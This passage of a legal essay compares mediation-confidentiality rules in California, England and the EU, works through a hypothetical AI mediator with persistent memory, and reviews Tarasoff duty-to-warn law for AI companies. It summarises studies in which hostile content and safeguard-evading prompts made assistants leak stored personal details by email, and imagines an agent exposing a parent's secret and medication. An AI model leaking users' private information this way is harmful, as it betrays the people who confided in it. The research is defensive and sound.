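The legislature did not adopt it. Many opponents argued that disclosure would inhibit settlement talks, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2018), and legislators compromised on a written warning. Section 1129, which FindLaw reproduces, took effect in 2019 and requires lawyers to give clients the warning before they agree to mediate. It must fit on a single printed page, in the client's preferred language and at least 12-point type, and the lawyer must have the client sign it. The model form explains that even private conversations with the lawyer will be unusable in a malpractice suit.

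The warning tells clients about the risk but doesn't let them use the evidence that confidentiality excludes. A client in Cassel's position today would face the same difficulty, except that his lawyers would have a signed page showing that he knew the risk. If a lawyer never provides the page, the settlement still stands. Public.Law's *Evidence Code section 1122* contains the one new exception. Disciplinary authorities can use communications about the warning to check whether the lawyer gave it, as long as those communications reveal nothing said or done in the mediation.

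AI providers could easily copy the form, and a signed page in plain language would inform users better than terms of service that few read. But a warning leaves users to choose between holding back and accepting the risk, and someone who turns to a chatbot in distress is badly placed to make that choice.

### Criminal and juvenile cases in California

California's rule is much weaker in criminal court. Section 1119 applies only to non-criminal proceedings, and the California Supreme Court noted in *Cassel* that the section would not protect a lawyer prosecuted for fraud. The Uniform Act, by contrast, requires a judge in a felony case to weigh the need for the evidence against confidentiality. If the husband confessed in mediation to breaking the jaw of Anna's brother, he would have less protection from prosecutors in California than in a state that follows the Uniform Act.

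Juvenile cases are more complicated because California classes them as civil. In *Rinaker v. Superior Court (People)* (1998), a California Court of Appeal case, prosecutors accused two minors of throwing rocks at Arsenio Torres's car. Torres had also brought a civil harassment case against them, which went to a volunteer mediator, Kristen Rinaker. The minors said Torres had admitted in mediation that he did not see who threw the rocks. They wanted Rinaker to testify if he told the juvenile court otherwise.

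The Court of Appeal held that section 1119 applied but had to yield to the minors' constitutional right to challenge a witness with his own inconsistent statements. The minors had not waived that right by agreeing to a confidential mediation, because they could not have known beforehand that Torres would contradict himself.

The judge still had to question Rinaker in private before deciding whether she should testify in court. If she did not remember the admission, her testimony would be useless. If Torres had only been exploring a compromise, his words might be poor evidence of what he saw. Rinaker had stressed this danger, since mediators ask people to consider hypotheticals and acknowledge each other's point of view. The judge could also ask whether the minors had other evidence as good as her testimony. They did not have to prove they lacked it, because a neutral mediator may be more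 believable than other witnesses. Justice Long made much the same point about the pastor in *State v. Williams*.

The same test would suit chatbot transcripts. A complete record removes doubt about what was said, but not about what the user meant. People use chatbots to rehearse arguments, write fiction and imagine the other side's case, so a judge who reads one sentence in isolation could easily mistake a hypothetical for a confession.

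An article in California Lawyer argued that the statute might protect less than it appeared to, because courts had made mediators testify in both *Rinaker* and a federal case, *Olam v. Congress Mortgage Co.* (1999). That overstates *Rinaker*, in which the court cancelled the order for the mediator's testimony pending a private hearing before the judge. In *Olam* the parties had waived confidentiality, although the mediator had not. Still, a reader of section 1119 alone would not have predicted either result.

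### England: secrecy unless someone abuses it

English courts protect settlement talks, including mediation, through the "without prejudice" rule. When people are genuinely trying to settle a dispute, neither side can later use what the other said in the talks as evidence against them. Lawyers often put the phrase at the top of a letter, but the letter's purpose matters more than the label.

The protection belongs to the parties jointly, so one of them cannot waive it alone. The mediator has a weaker position than under the Uniform Act. In *Farm Assist v DEFRA* (2009), a company claimed that it had settled a dispute with a government department under economic duress, and the department wanted the mediator's evidence. The High Court accepted that she had her own right to confidentiality but refused to excuse her from testifying, because the interests of justice outweighed that right.

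Lord Justice Robert Walker summarised the main exceptions in *Unilever v Procter & Gamble* (2000). A party can prove that the talks produced a settlement, or that it should be set aside for fraud, misrepresentation or undue influence. A party can also reveal what the other side said if secrecy would conceal perjury, blackmail or other "unambiguous impropriety".

English judges apply that last exception narrowly. In *Savings & Investment Bank v Fincken* (2003), a bank wanted to use a man's admission that he owned shares he had left out of a sworn statement of his assets. The Court of Appeal refused, because people have to be able to admit awkward facts while they negotiate, and the exception is for those who abuse the negotiations. If Anna's husband merely admitted moving $80,000 to his cousin, the admission would probably stay secret. His plan to leave the money out of a future sworn statement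 comes closer to abuse.

#### Ferster v Ferster

In *Ferster v Ferster* (2016), three brothers owned an online gaming business, and Jonathan was in litigation with Warren and Stuart over it. A mediation failed, but the brothers kept exchanging offers through the mediator. Warren and Stuart then sent an email through the mediator, offering to sell Jonathan their shares for more than they had previously asked. They said they had learned of further wrongdoing by him, and threatened him with contempt proceedings and criminal consequences if he did not accept.

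Jonathan was already suing his brothers for treating him unfairly as a shareholder, and he asked to add the email to his case. They replied that it was part of confidential settlement talks. The High Court allowed him to use it, and the Court of Appeal agreed.

Tough bargaining alone did not make settlement talks admissible. People negotiating a settlement often threaten to continue a lawsuit, and the rule would be worthless if every such threat were admissible. Lord Justice Floyd found that this email went further. The brothers had threatened Jonathan's liberty and reputation as well as his position in the lawsuit. They wanted the extra money for themselves, although any wrong he had done was to the company, and they had not tried to connect the higher price to the loss from the alleged wrongdoing.

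A mediator carried the threat, but this gave it no extra protection. The threat was also in writing, so the court did not have to choose between different memories of the conversation. Proof was a greater problem in *Motorola v Hytera* (2021), where Motorola relied on its own witnesses' account of what Hytera, a Chinese radio maker, had said in settlement meetings about moving assets out of reach. The Court of Appeal required the evidence to show unambiguous impropriety, not just an arguable case of it. Chat transcripts would usually settle what someone typed, so English courts would spend more of their effort deciding what it meant.

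California's statute would probably have kept the *Ferster* email out of the brothers' civil case, because they sent it through the mediator to try to settle. Under the Uniform Act, the result might depend on whether the threat amounted to a crime such as extortion. The English court could ask more directly whether the brothers had misused the protection.

### The European Union: an open standard for preventing harm

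The EU's 2008 Mediation Directive covers cross-border civil and commercial disputes, although member states can apply the same rules to domestic disputes. Article 7 requires them to ensure that courts in civil and commercial cases cannot compel mediators, or the people who administer a mediation, to give evidence about it, unless the parties agree otherwise.

Article 7 also has two exceptions. A court can compel evidence about the terms of a settlement when it is needed to carry out or enforce the agreement. A court can also compel evidence when "overriding considerations of public policy" make it necessary, in particular to protect the best interests of children or "to prevent harm to the physical or psychological integrity of a person". The words "in particular" show that these are examples, so a court could recognise other reasons.

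Article 7's exception for harm is broader than the Uniform Act's exception for threats because it includes psychological harm and doesn't require a threat. If the husband calmly described years of beating Anna, a court could decide that it needed the mediator's evidence to protect her, whereas the Uniform Act would keep that history privileged in the divorce. Article 7 is also narrower, because the disclosure must be necessary. The Act lets in a threat of violence regardless of how much other evidence there is.

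Article 7 leaves much to national law. It protects mediators and administrators from being compelled to give evidence, but it does not stop Anna from testifying about what her husband said. It also does not specify whether a mediator should call the police. Member states can adopt stricter confidentiality rules.

Germany's Mediation Act of 2012 fills some of these gaps. Section 4 imposes a duty of confidentiality on mediators and the people who help conduct the mediation, and requires the mediator to explain to the parties how far it extends. The duty does not apply where public policy requires disclosure, especially to prevent a danger to a child's welfare or serious harm to someone's physical or psychological integrity. The Directive's version does not include the word "serious". The German Act also exempts facts that are obvious or too trivial to need secrecy.

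Germany's criminal code also imposes a duty to disclose. Under section 138, anyone who credibly learns of a planned murder, or of certain other grave crimes, commits an offence if they fail to tell the authorities or the intended victim while there is still time to prevent it. A mediator who believed that the husband was going to kill Anna would therefore have to report it. Angry words that the mediator reasonably dismissed would not trigger the duty. For an AI service, it would be unclear who had "learned" of the plan. If no employee had read the transcript, the duty would probably not apply.

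### Does secrecy make people more candid?

Like the Uniform Mediation Act, each of these systems assumes that secrecy makes people more candid, and the evidence is just as thin. In *Foxgate*, the California Supreme Court supported the claim with a drafters' note from the Uniform Act and a 1984 note in the *Harvard Law Review*. The California Law Revision Commission described a "broad consensus" that candour is critical to mediation, but for this it cited only court decisions, the Uniform Act and a law-review article.

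The history of California's warning gives some reason to doubt that the secrecy rules made clients speak more freely. Proskauer's *California Imposes New Mediation Disclosure Requirement on Attorneys* (2018) traced the requirement to legislators' concern that clients did not know about the rules. Clients who had never heard of the rules can't have been responding to them. Their lawyers knew the rules, however, and may have advised them differently as a result. Mediators also promise confidentiality at the start, and clients may rely on that promise without knowing what the statute adds.

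Settlement rates would be an imperfect test of whether secrecy makes people more candid. A state with strict secrecy may also have more court-ordered mediation or different kinds of cases. People can also settle without being candid, or speak candidly and find no basis for agreement. Researchers would need to know what people held back, which is hard to find out when the sessions are secret. Comparing Californian mediations before and after 2019 might show whether a prominent warning puts people off, but it would not isolate the effect of secrecy.

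Even if some protection encourages candour, an absolute rule doesn't necessarily produce more of it than a rule with a few well-known exceptions. The Commission reviewed the available evidence and still recommended an exception for misconduct by lawyers. Opponents' claim that this exception would chill negotiations was a prediction, though it may have been correct.

### A list, a near-absolute rule or a standard

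The best argument for California's rule is that people need to know before they speak whether a court will hear what they say. A participant can't easily predict which later dispute a judge will find important enough to justify disclosure. A firm rule also leaves judges few choices to get wrong and avoids arguments over each document, which the California Supreme Court said in *Simmons* was one of the legislature's aims. But the rule is less predictable than it looks, since a criminal prosecution or a constitutional right can defeat it, and it hides the most wrongdoing of the three. In Cassel's case, secrecy kept the best evidence of what happened out of court, though his allegations may have been false.

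A closed list like the Uniform Act's takes longer to explain, but a mediator can tell the parties in advance that threats of violence and complaints against their lawyers are not secret. Its strongest advantage is that legislators decide openly which harms justify overriding secrecy, instead of leaving the choice to a judge who may be influenced by one sympathetic case. Under such a list, Cassel could have used the conversations against his lawyers, and Anna could have used the threat in her divorce. But wrongs that the drafters did not foresee, or chose to leave out, stay hidden. A list also leaves some discretion, as the split over the balancing test in *State v. Williams* shows.

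An open standard can deal with cases a list misses. *Ferster* is the best argument for one, because a legislature would struggle to describe in advance every way someone might abuse settlement talks. England's exception is fairly predictable for a standard, because judges have limited it to clear abuse and published their reasons for decades. Article 7 gives judges more room for error. Its phrase "psychological integrity" could cover anything from a campaign of terror to the ordinary distress of a divorce, and a judge who knows that someone later came to harm may think the danger was more obvious than it was.

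The choice also depends on who applies the rule. A judge using an open standard hears both sides, gives reasons and can be overruled on appeal. An AI provider deciding whether to report a user usually hears from neither the user nor the person at risk, and it may never have to explain its decision. A closed list is therefore a better model for providers' own disclosures, while courts deciding whether to admit a transcript can safely have more discretion.

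## An AI mediator that remembers: a worked hypothetical

Legislators and judges wrote the rules on mediation with human mediators in mind. To see how those rules would apply to an AI mediator, suppose that Ruth and Paul are separating and have a six-year-old daughter, Ellie. They live in a state that has adopted the Uniform Mediation Act unchanged, and they pay an online company that advertises AI mediation. The company's agent talks to them together, then holds a caucus with each by text. It keeps one persistent memory for the whole case.

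In her caucus, Ruth types that she may take a job in Denver and hasn't told Paul. In his, Paul mentions that he takes medication for depression. When the agent passes on Ruth's proposal that he see Ellie every second weekend, he writes, "I could kill her for this," and then asks about the school holidays. They eventually settle. Paul likes the agent and keeps it as a personal assistant, with its memory intact and access to his email.

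### Is this a mediation at all?

The agent helped Ruth and Paul negotiate a voluntary agreement, as a mediator does. But the Act defines a mediator as "an individual who conducts a mediation", and software is probably not an individual.

The Maine Legislature's bill supports that reading. It defines "person" to include corporations, partnerships, governments and other legal entities as well as individuals, and uses that word for the parties and other participants, but not for the mediator. The company therefore can't be the mediator, and the agent, which isn't a legal entity, has an even weaker claim. Illinois's version, reproduced in LegalFix's *710 ILCS 35*, refers to an individual who "holds himself or herself out as a mediator".

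Ruth and Paul could reasonably reply that the Act also covers mediation provided by a "person" that presents itself as offering mediation, which the company does. The drafters wanted the Act's scope to follow people's reasonable expectations, and they didn't require mediators to have any particular qualifications. Their notes on the definition never explain the word "individual", and in 2001 they almost certainly weren't choosing between humans and machines. But their example of such a provider was a community centre whose volunteer helps neighbours settle a quarrel. Even if the company could take the place of the centre, no human did the volunteer's job in this case. Courts also tend to read privileges narrowly, because they keep out relevant evidence, so the parents would probably lose.

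Ruth and Paul couldn't solve the problem by contract, because the drafters' notes rule out expanding the privilege by agreement. Without a mediation under the Act, they would also lose its other protections, including the ban on mediators' reports to the judge and the right to bring a lawyer or friend. The Act also requires mediators to disclose conflicts of interest, so a human mediator who already worked as Paul's secretary would have to tell Ruth. If the agent had already been Paul's assistant, the Act would not require anyone to tell her.

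The answer could change if an employee of the company read the messages and decided what to propose. That employee might then be the individual who conducts the mediation, with the agent as a tool. An employee who only watched for technical faults probably would not be conducting it.

The Act also covers statements people make while considering mediation or hiring a mediator, such as explaining the dispute to an intake clerk. Ruth's message about Denver might therefore be privileged if she typed it to a chatbot that books human mediators, but not if she typed it to one that replaces them. This is odd, because she has more need to be candid with the second chatbot.

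### Who could keep the messages out of court?

If a judge treated the process as a mediation anyway, Ruth and Paul would be parties, and each could stop anyone, including the company, from disclosing the messages in a legal proceeding. The mediator's own privilege would have no obvious holder, because the agent can't assert rights in court and the company isn't an individual. But according to the drafters' notes, the parties can still assert their privilege when a mediator has lost the right to do so. A court could therefore protect the parents without deciding whether software has legal rights.

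The company might also claim to be a "nonparty participant". The category is meant for experts, friends and others who take part, but corporations can qualify. The company would then control evidence only of its own communications, but those might include everything the agent wrote. If Ruth claimed that the agent had pushed her into a bad settlement, the company could try to withhold those communications, as in *Cassel*. The Act's exception for malpractice claims would help her only if the court accepted that a software company can commit malpractice.

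### A human mediator with an AI note-taker

If a human mediator, Helen, instead ran the sessions and an AI tool transcribed and summarised them, this would plainly be a mediation. The transcript and summary should be privileged, since they record or draw on what the parties said. Ruth or Paul could stop the note-taking company from producing them in a lawsuit if they found out in time.

Some mediators fear that using such a tool would itself destroy the privilege. In *Does a Mediator Blow Privilege By Using AI?*, Kelly (2026) considers a mediator who puts confidential information into an AI tool to produce a timeline. Kelly, who helped to shape both California's statute and the Uniform Act, thinks California would protect the timeline in a civil case, whether a person or a program made it. He is less confident about states that protect mediation through a privilege. Users of public chatbots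 typically agree that the company may review, train on or share their conversations, and a judge might decide that a mediator who accepted those terms had waived the privilege by conduct.

That fear seems overstated under the Uniform Act, which requires express waiver, so Helen couldn't waive Ruth and Paul's privilege by accepting a company's terms. The danger is greater in states with other privilege statutes and in federal courts, where, as Kelly notes, judges sometimes decline to protect mediation communications at all.

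The privilege also doesn't control what the note-taking company does outside court. There, the parents depend on Helen's choice of tool, and mediation bodies have started to advise on it. The International Bar Association's *Guidelines on the use of generative AI in mediation* (2025) suggest uses for AI, describe its risks and provide a sample statement for telling participants about its use. Slaw's *AI in Mediation* (2026) recommended them as a reference point for Canadian mediators, because its author knew of no Canadian body with its own guidelines.

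The most practical advice concerns consent and storage. In Britain, the Family Mediation Council's *Guidance on the use of AI in Family Mediation* (2026) tells mediators to get clients' consent to the tool and to any storage of their data, find out where the data goes, and check again whenever the product or its terms change. Virginia Courts' *Best Practices for the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Technology*, dated 31 July 2026, warns against recording or transcribing without every participant's consent, and tells mediators to ask how long a company keeps the information and how it destroys it. The guide sensibly recommends checking the company's policies, but adds that mediators can "just ask" a general chatbot about its privacy protocols. Mediators shouldn't rely on the answer, because a chatbot can be confidently wrong about the company that runs it.

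Other bodies focus on the mediator's own judgement. The Singapore Mediation Centre's *Prompt Engineering Guide for Mediators* (2026) includes a statement in which the mediator acknowledges that AI output may contain errors and biases and promises to assess it independently rather than treat it as the final authority. The American Arbitration Association's *AAAi Standards for AI in ADR* (alternative dispute resolution) makes mediators and other neutrals responsible for confirming that outside tools are secure. UMass Amherst (2026) reported on guidance from two online dispute resolution bodies that calls for consistent human oversight and holds practitioners responsible for decisions they make with AI.

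The strictest rule applies to ombuds, a related profession whose members hear complaints within an organisation in confidence. MWI's *AI Policy for Ombuds* (2026) bans AI note-takers from ombuds' meetings with the people who consult them, because the tools create records of conversations that are supposed to be off the record. The same reasoning would justify keeping AI note-takers out of a mediation caucus.

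A mediator may not know that an AI tool is present. The Civil Mediation Council, another British body, publicised one mediator's account of a tool that appeared uninvited in a session, and surveyed mediators until July 2026 on what guidance they needed. Brazil's national council of mediation and arbitration institutions has also been working on guidelines, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Ethics of the Co-Pilot*. Most of this advice assumes that a human professional will read it and take responsibility for the result, but Ruth and Paul's original arrangement has no such person.

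### Ruth's secret reaches Paul

In the earlier case, where the agent is the mediator, Paul asks in his next session why Ruth won't accept alternate weeks with Ellie. The agent replies that alternate weeks would be difficult if Ruth moves to Denver.

This could happen because of how assistants commonly use memory. *PersistBench* (2026), a set of tests for long-term memory, describes evidence that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini usually add a fixed set of stored memories to the model's input at the start of each conversation. If the mediation agent worked the same way, Ruth's secret would already be in the input when Paul typed his question, and only the model's judgement would keep it out of the reply.

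Researchers often assess that judgement using Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that information should move only in ways that fit the setting where someone shared it. For example, a patient's diagnosis can properly go to a specialist but not to an employer. CIMemories, a 2025 benchmark by Mireshghallah and colleagues, applies the theory to stored facts about a user. For each task and recipient, some facts are necessary to share and others are inappropriate. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) cites violation rates of up to 69% on frontier models.

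That figure is the worst result, not the average, and newer models may do better. They would need to do much better, because a mediator who revealed even one caucus secret in a hundred would soon lose all their clients. A model also can't pass by ignoring its memory, since it would leave out facts the task requires.

Blocking only the statements that Ruth marks as secret would not be enough. She might never mention Denver, but she might ask about schools in Colorado one day and about ending a lease early on another. An agent that combined the two questions could reveal a move she had never disclosed. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) introduced MemJoin, a benchmark for hidden privacy risks that arise across sessions.

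The Act's privilege would not help Ruth, because it applies only in legal proceedings and Paul learned about Denver at home. She might sue the company for breaking a promise of secrecy, as she could sue a human mediator. The job offer itself was never privileged, so Paul's lawyer could now demand the offer letter and ask the family court to stop Ellie from moving.

The most direct remedy would be to keep separate memories for the two parents. The company would have to enforce the separation before anything reached the model, instead of instructing the model to be discreet. If Ruth's entries never entered the input for Paul's sessions, the model could not repeat them to him. *Authorization Before Context* (2026) proposes this kind of boundary to stop an agent's memory from leaking between audiences.

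Mediators are useful partly because they know what both sides have said in private, and an agent with a separate sealed memory for each side can't put that information together. Suppose Ruth would sell her share of the house for $180,000 and Paul would pay up to $200,000. A mediator who has heard both figures knows that a deal is possible and can keep the talks going.

The company could add a small program that compares the two figures and reports only whether they overlap. If Paul entered $200,000 and the program reported an overlap, he would still learn that Ruth would accept $200,000 or less. He could soon find her minimum by trying lower figures, so the program would have to limit each parent to one attempt. Most caucus secrets aren't numbers, so a program could not compare them as easily.

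### Paul's medication in an email to the school

Eight months later, Paul asks his assistant to email Ellie's school about collecting her on Thursdays. The assistant writes that Paul may sometimes be late because of his medication for depression. Separate memories would not have prevented this, because the fact came from Paul's own caucus.

Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026), in *FORGETMENOT*, showed that a commercial agent can leak memories by email. In June and July 2026 they audited ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika, a companion app. They created two fictional users with unusual personal details, so any detail an agent later repeated almost certainly came from memory and not from general knowledge. Over about 3,800 sessions, they gave the agents these details in conversation and then tried to retrieve them, using both direct questions and prompts designed to get around their safeguards.

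In a separate demonstration with Gemini, 31.9% of the tested details leaked to an outside email recipient, including highly sensitive ones. This shows that an agent with both memory and email can send private facts to people who were never part of the conversation. Because the demonstration used hostile outside content, it doesn't show how often an assistant would make the mistake in Paul's email without an attack.

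The researchers also pasted in text that contained phrases such as "remember this". Copilot then stored 25% more personal information than it did after ordinary conversation, Claude 15% more and Gemini 10% more. Separating parents often paste each other's messages into a chatbot for help replying. If one of Ruth's emails told Paul to remember Ellie's therapy appointment, the agent might store the appointment even though Paul only wanted help with his answer.

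Paul's continued use of the agent also makes it hard to tell when the mediation ended. The Act's drafters considered and rejected California's ten-day limit because a standard form could extend the mediation and protect unrelated conversations for years. They left the question to judges. A company could create the same problem by writing in its terms that the mediation lasts as long as the account stays open. Without such a term, Paul's later messages about the school would not be mediation communications, but the agent's memory would mix them with remarks from his caucus. A judge might have to go through that memory entry by entry.

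### An angry remark becomes a "threat"

Paul wrote "I could kill her for this" and went straight on to the school holidays. Most human mediators would have put the remark down to frustration. But an agent's memory entries have to be short, so the software might reduce the exchange to "Paul has threatened to kill Ruth", which leaves out what provoked him, his wording and how quickly he moved on.

The summary could also change the legal result. The Act doesn't protect threats of violence, but Paul could argue that he had used a figure of speech. A judge who saw only the memory entry would have little reason to believe him. If the company deleted transcripts sooner than memories, the entry would outlast the transcript he needed to defend himself.

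Zaman and Hoque (2026) found in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* that software already decides most of what ChatGPT remembers. They studied 179,057 ChatGPT conversations that 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan donated, along with 7,051 saved memories from 766 of those people. They used a language model to identify health information in both, and agreed with 94% of its decisions in a sample of 200. About 21% of the conversations contained personal health information.

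To find out what had prompted each memory, Jarin and colleagues searched the user's preceding message for requests such as "remember this", in several languages and allowing for misspellings. ChatGPT had saved 95.36% of the memories without such a request, close to the 96% reported in an earlier study they cite. Paul would therefore probably not have chosen what his memory file contained. The users didn't necessarily object, since many people are glad when an assistant remembers what they can't eat.

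Zaman and Hoque also argue that ChatGPT's memory turns temporary symptoms into permanent traits, which would be close to turning a moment of anger into a threat. Their evidence for this is weaker, because they give examples, such as a cough and an evening fever saved as ongoing conditions, but didn't measure how often this happened. High-risk information was no more common in the memories than in the conversations, at about 3.6% of each. Symptoms made up 16% of the health disclosures in conversations but only about 4% of those in memories.

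The study also covers only ChatGPT's older system of saved memories, which was no longer the default by September 2026. Because the study was about health, it doesn't show how often memory software mistakes an angry remark for a threat. The safest design would store Paul's exact words, the date and what he was replying to, or store nothing about the remark.

### Shredded notes and deleted memories

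Many human mediators avoid these problems by keeping few records. ORBC's *Updated Mediation procedures* (2025), which cover a British government scheme, state that mediators will not take minutes. Mediators elsewhere commonly destroy their notes when a case closes. They may still remember what they heard, and someone may seek their testimony in court, as the defence sought the pastor's in *State v. Williams*. But human memory fades, and nobody can copy it into one party's personal assistant.

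An AI mediation company could get a similar effect by setting an expiry date for caucus records. Once Ruth and Paul had signed their settlement and saved their own copies, the company would delete the caucus transcripts and everything the agent had remembered from them. The email to the school could not draw on Paul's caucus, and no entry about a threat would remain. But an expiry date would not protect Ruth's secret during the mediation, when it is most useful to Paul. A court order to preserve records would override the expiry date. Deletion could also hurt Ruth if Paul had made a real threat, or if she later wanted to prove that the agent had treated her unfairly.

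Deletion is also less reliable than shredding paper. After Jarin and colleagues deleted everything the five services allowed them to delete, the agents disclosed far less, but all five still revealed some of the details, including information about health and self-harm. A company that promised to forget a caucus would need to test whether its agent could still repeat any of it.

If users could see and correct their entries, Paul could replace "has threatened to kill Ruth" with what he actually wrote. A parent who had made a real threat could also delete the record of it, so the company might keep the original words alongside any correction. The memory page would have to show each parent only the entries from their own caucus and the joint sessions, or it would reveal the other parent's secrets.

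Paul also can't correct an entry he can't see. Jarin and colleagues found that the memories users could view contained about 20% less information, on average, than the agents had stored. ChatGPT's newer memory summary doesn't show individual entries by default, according to Zaman and Hoque, which makes it even harder to find one damaging sentence.

Another approach is to stop sensitive information from entering long-term memory. Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *What should AI forget?*, asked 146 people about things they had told an AI and later wanted it to forget. The researchers sorted the 179 incidents into 15 categories, including emotionally vulnerable experiences as well as the kinds of information that privacy laws usually list. They then built FENCE, which lets users choose categories in advance. The assistant can still use a conversation in one of those categories until the conversation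 ends, but the software keeps it out of long-term memory unless the user makes an exception.

Fifteen people compared FENCE with ordinary memory settings and found it more usable and trustworthy. This shows they liked the design but doesn't show that it catches every disclosure. Its main advantage over a temporary chat is that users don't have to decide before each conversation whether it should be remembered. Paul, for example, could hardly have known when he logged in that he would lose his temper.

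A mediation company wouldn't need to detect sensitive topics, because it could treat everything in a caucus as sensitive. It could let the mediating agent remember both caucuses until the parents settled or gave up, with strict limits on what each session could reveal. It could also start Paul's assistant with an empty memory. Paul would then have to give the assistant the custody schedule himself, which would take about a minute.

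## Tarasoff: a therapist's duty to protect, and whether AI companies should owe one

A mediator who hears a threat can usually choose whether to report it. In most American states a therapist has less choice, because of a murder in Berkeley, California, in 1969. Prosenjit Poddar, a graduate student at the University of California, was an outpatient at the university's hospital. On 20 August he told his psychologist, Lawrence Moore, that he was going to kill a young woman when she came home from a summer in Brazil. He didn't name her, but it was easy to work out that he meant Tatiana Tarasoff.

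Moore and two colleagues decided to have Poddar committed for observation, and Moore asked the campus police to help. Officers detained him, thought he was rational, and let him go when he promised to stay away from Tarasoff. The head of psychiatry, Harvey Powelson, then asked the police to return Moore's letter, ordered staff to destroy the copies and Moore's therapy notes, and stopped any further attempt to confine Poddar. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents. Poddar persuaded her brother to share an apartment with him near her home, and killed her on 27 October.

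Tatiana Tarasoff's parents sued the university, the therapists and the police. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976), the Supreme Court of California was deciding only whether the parents had a valid claim, so it took their account as true. Four of the seven judges held that a therapist whose patient presents a serious danger of violence must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

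### What the court required

The common law doesn't normally require people to control someone else's behaviour or to warn the people it endangers. It makes an exception for anyone with a special relationship to the dangerous person or the potential victim. The court held that Poddar's relationship with his therapists was enough, although Tarasoff had never been their patient. Courts in other states had already held doctors liable for failing to warn a patient's family about a contagious disease.

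The campus police also knew about the threat and had detained Poddar, but the court found that they had no special relationship with him or with Tarasoff, so they had no duty to warn her. Knowing about a threat would therefore not be enough to make an AI company liable under *Tarasoff*. A plaintiff would have to persuade a judge that the company's relationship with its user was more like the therapist's relationship with Poddar than the police officers'.

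The duty begins when a therapist concludes that a patient is seriously dangerous, or when a competent therapist would have done so. The American Psychiatric Association objected that therapists' predictions of violence were wrong more often than right. The majority answered that it was asking for ordinary professional skill, not perfect foresight, and that Moore and his colleagues had predicted the killing. It considered some unnecessary warnings acceptable for the sake of saving lives, partly because a warning, unlike commitment to a hospital, doesn't lock the patient up.

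Justice Mosk agreed that the parents could sue, but only because the therapists had allegedly predicted the danger. He would not have held therapists liable for dangers they *should* have predicted, because he doubted the profession had any reliable standard for predicting them.

Reasonable care may mean warning the victim or someone likely to tell her, calling the police, or taking some other step. Moore had called the police, but the majority of the Supreme Court of California still thought the parents could argue that he should have done more. However, the court also told therapists not to reveal threats routinely, because patients often make threats but rarely carry them out. A therapist should disclose only what is necessary to prevent the danger, and do it discreetly.

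The 1976 opinion referred to a "foreseeable" victim. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the same court looked for a clearly defined victim or group of victims. Most states now require a victim whom the therapist could identify.

If Anna's husband told a therapist, "If Anna gets the house, I'll kill her," the victim would be obvious, but the therapist would still have to judge whether he meant it. *The Tarasoff Rule* (Johnson, Persad and Sisti, 2014) advises therapists to ask the patient whether he intends to act and has the means, and to tell him that they will warn others if the threat is sincere. It cites evidence that therapists who discussed a warning with the patient beforehand reported that the relationship was unharmed or even improved, whereas unannounced warnings damaged it. An AI agent could ask the same questions immediately, while a company reviewer who reads the transcript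 hours later usually can't.

### A duty in some states, a permission in others

Some courts at first took the duty much further. *Status of the Psychiatric Duty to Protect, Circa 2006* (Soulier, Maislen and Beck, 2010) describes a Delaware case in which a court held a psychiatrist liable for a fatal car accident that his patient caused 500 miles away, five and a half months after leaving hospital. Therapists lobbied for statutes to limit their liability, and 37 states had passed one by the time of the study. Under Arizona's, for example, a therapist can be liable only if a patient explicitly threatens imminent serious harm to an identifiable victim, apparently intends to carry out the threat, and is able to do so.

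The states still disagree about whether therapists must act. *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) counts 29 states that impose a duty to warn or protect, 17 that only permit disclosure, and four that have adopted neither rule. Other surveys give different totals. Johnson and colleagues explain that some state courts have said only that they would recognise a duty in the right case, and researchers classify those states differently. States also change their rules. New York replaced its permission with a duty in 2013, after the mass shootings in Aurora and Newtown, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures.

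Allowing therapists to break confidence, rather than requiring them to, gives them more freedom but not necessarily more protection. The permission shields a therapist who discloses from a lawsuit by the patient, but it doesn't clearly shield one who stays silent from a lawsuit by the victim's family.

Soulier and colleagues examined 70 appellate cases from 1985 to 2006 over a failure to warn or protect. Defendants won 47, plaintiffs won six, and the other 17 went back to lower courts for further proceedings. Cases from states that permit but don't require a warning were sent back more often (7 of 14) than cases from states that impose a duty (10 of 51). The difference fell just short of statistical significance, and a search of appeals misses most cases that settled.

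One likely explanation is that a detailed duty also makes clear when a therapist has *no* duty. In states with mandatory statutes, the most common reason defendants won was that the patient had never told the therapist about a threat to a specific person. In one Virginia case, a 21-year-old man killed his mother three days after leaving a psychiatric hospital, and his father's lawsuit failed for that reason. AI companies might likewise prefer a narrow statutory duty to an open-ended negligence rule, because it would make clear when they could do nothing without risking liability.

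### Warning the victim without testifying against the patient

A therapist who warns a victim has broken confidence, but the patient may still be able to keep the therapist from testifying. In *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), the US Supreme Court recognised a psychotherapist's privilege in federal courts. It reasoned that even the possibility of disclosure could keep patients from speaking freely, and that denying the privilege would give courts little evidence. The Court added in a footnote that the privilege would have to give way if disclosure by the therapist were the only way to avert a serious threat of harm. Lower courts have disagreed about whether the footnote allows a therapist to testify after the danger has passed.

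*United States v. Chase*, a 2003 Ninth Circuit case, involved Steven Chase, a psychiatric patient in Oregon who showed his psychiatrist, Kay Dieter, a list of names and addresses that included two FBI agents. He said that he had thought about killing the people on it. Dieter told him that if he said specifically whom he planned to kill, she would have to warn them. Two months later, after he called her in distress, her employer's lawyer advised her to contact the police. She did, and then repeated his threats to the FBI.

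Dieter saw Chase again a few days later without telling him about any of this. Her supervisors had asked her to find out more about his plans, and he told her he had now located all but four of the people on his list. The next day he told a telephone operator at the clinic that "people are going to die" if federal agents came for him. The agents arrested him. At trial, Dieter testified about the therapy sessions. The jury acquitted Chase of the charges based on his threats to her, but convicted him for what he said to the operator.

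The appeals court held that Dieter had been right to alert the authorities but should not have testified. It upheld the conviction because the jury had rejected the charge her testimony supported. According to PsychRights' *Ninth Circuit Refuses to Recognize*, the main reason she should not have testified was that a duty to warn exists because someone must act quickly, and that urgency has usually passed by the time of a trial. One judge disagreed, arguing that the jury's need for the whole truth outweighed whatever was left of the therapeutic relationship.

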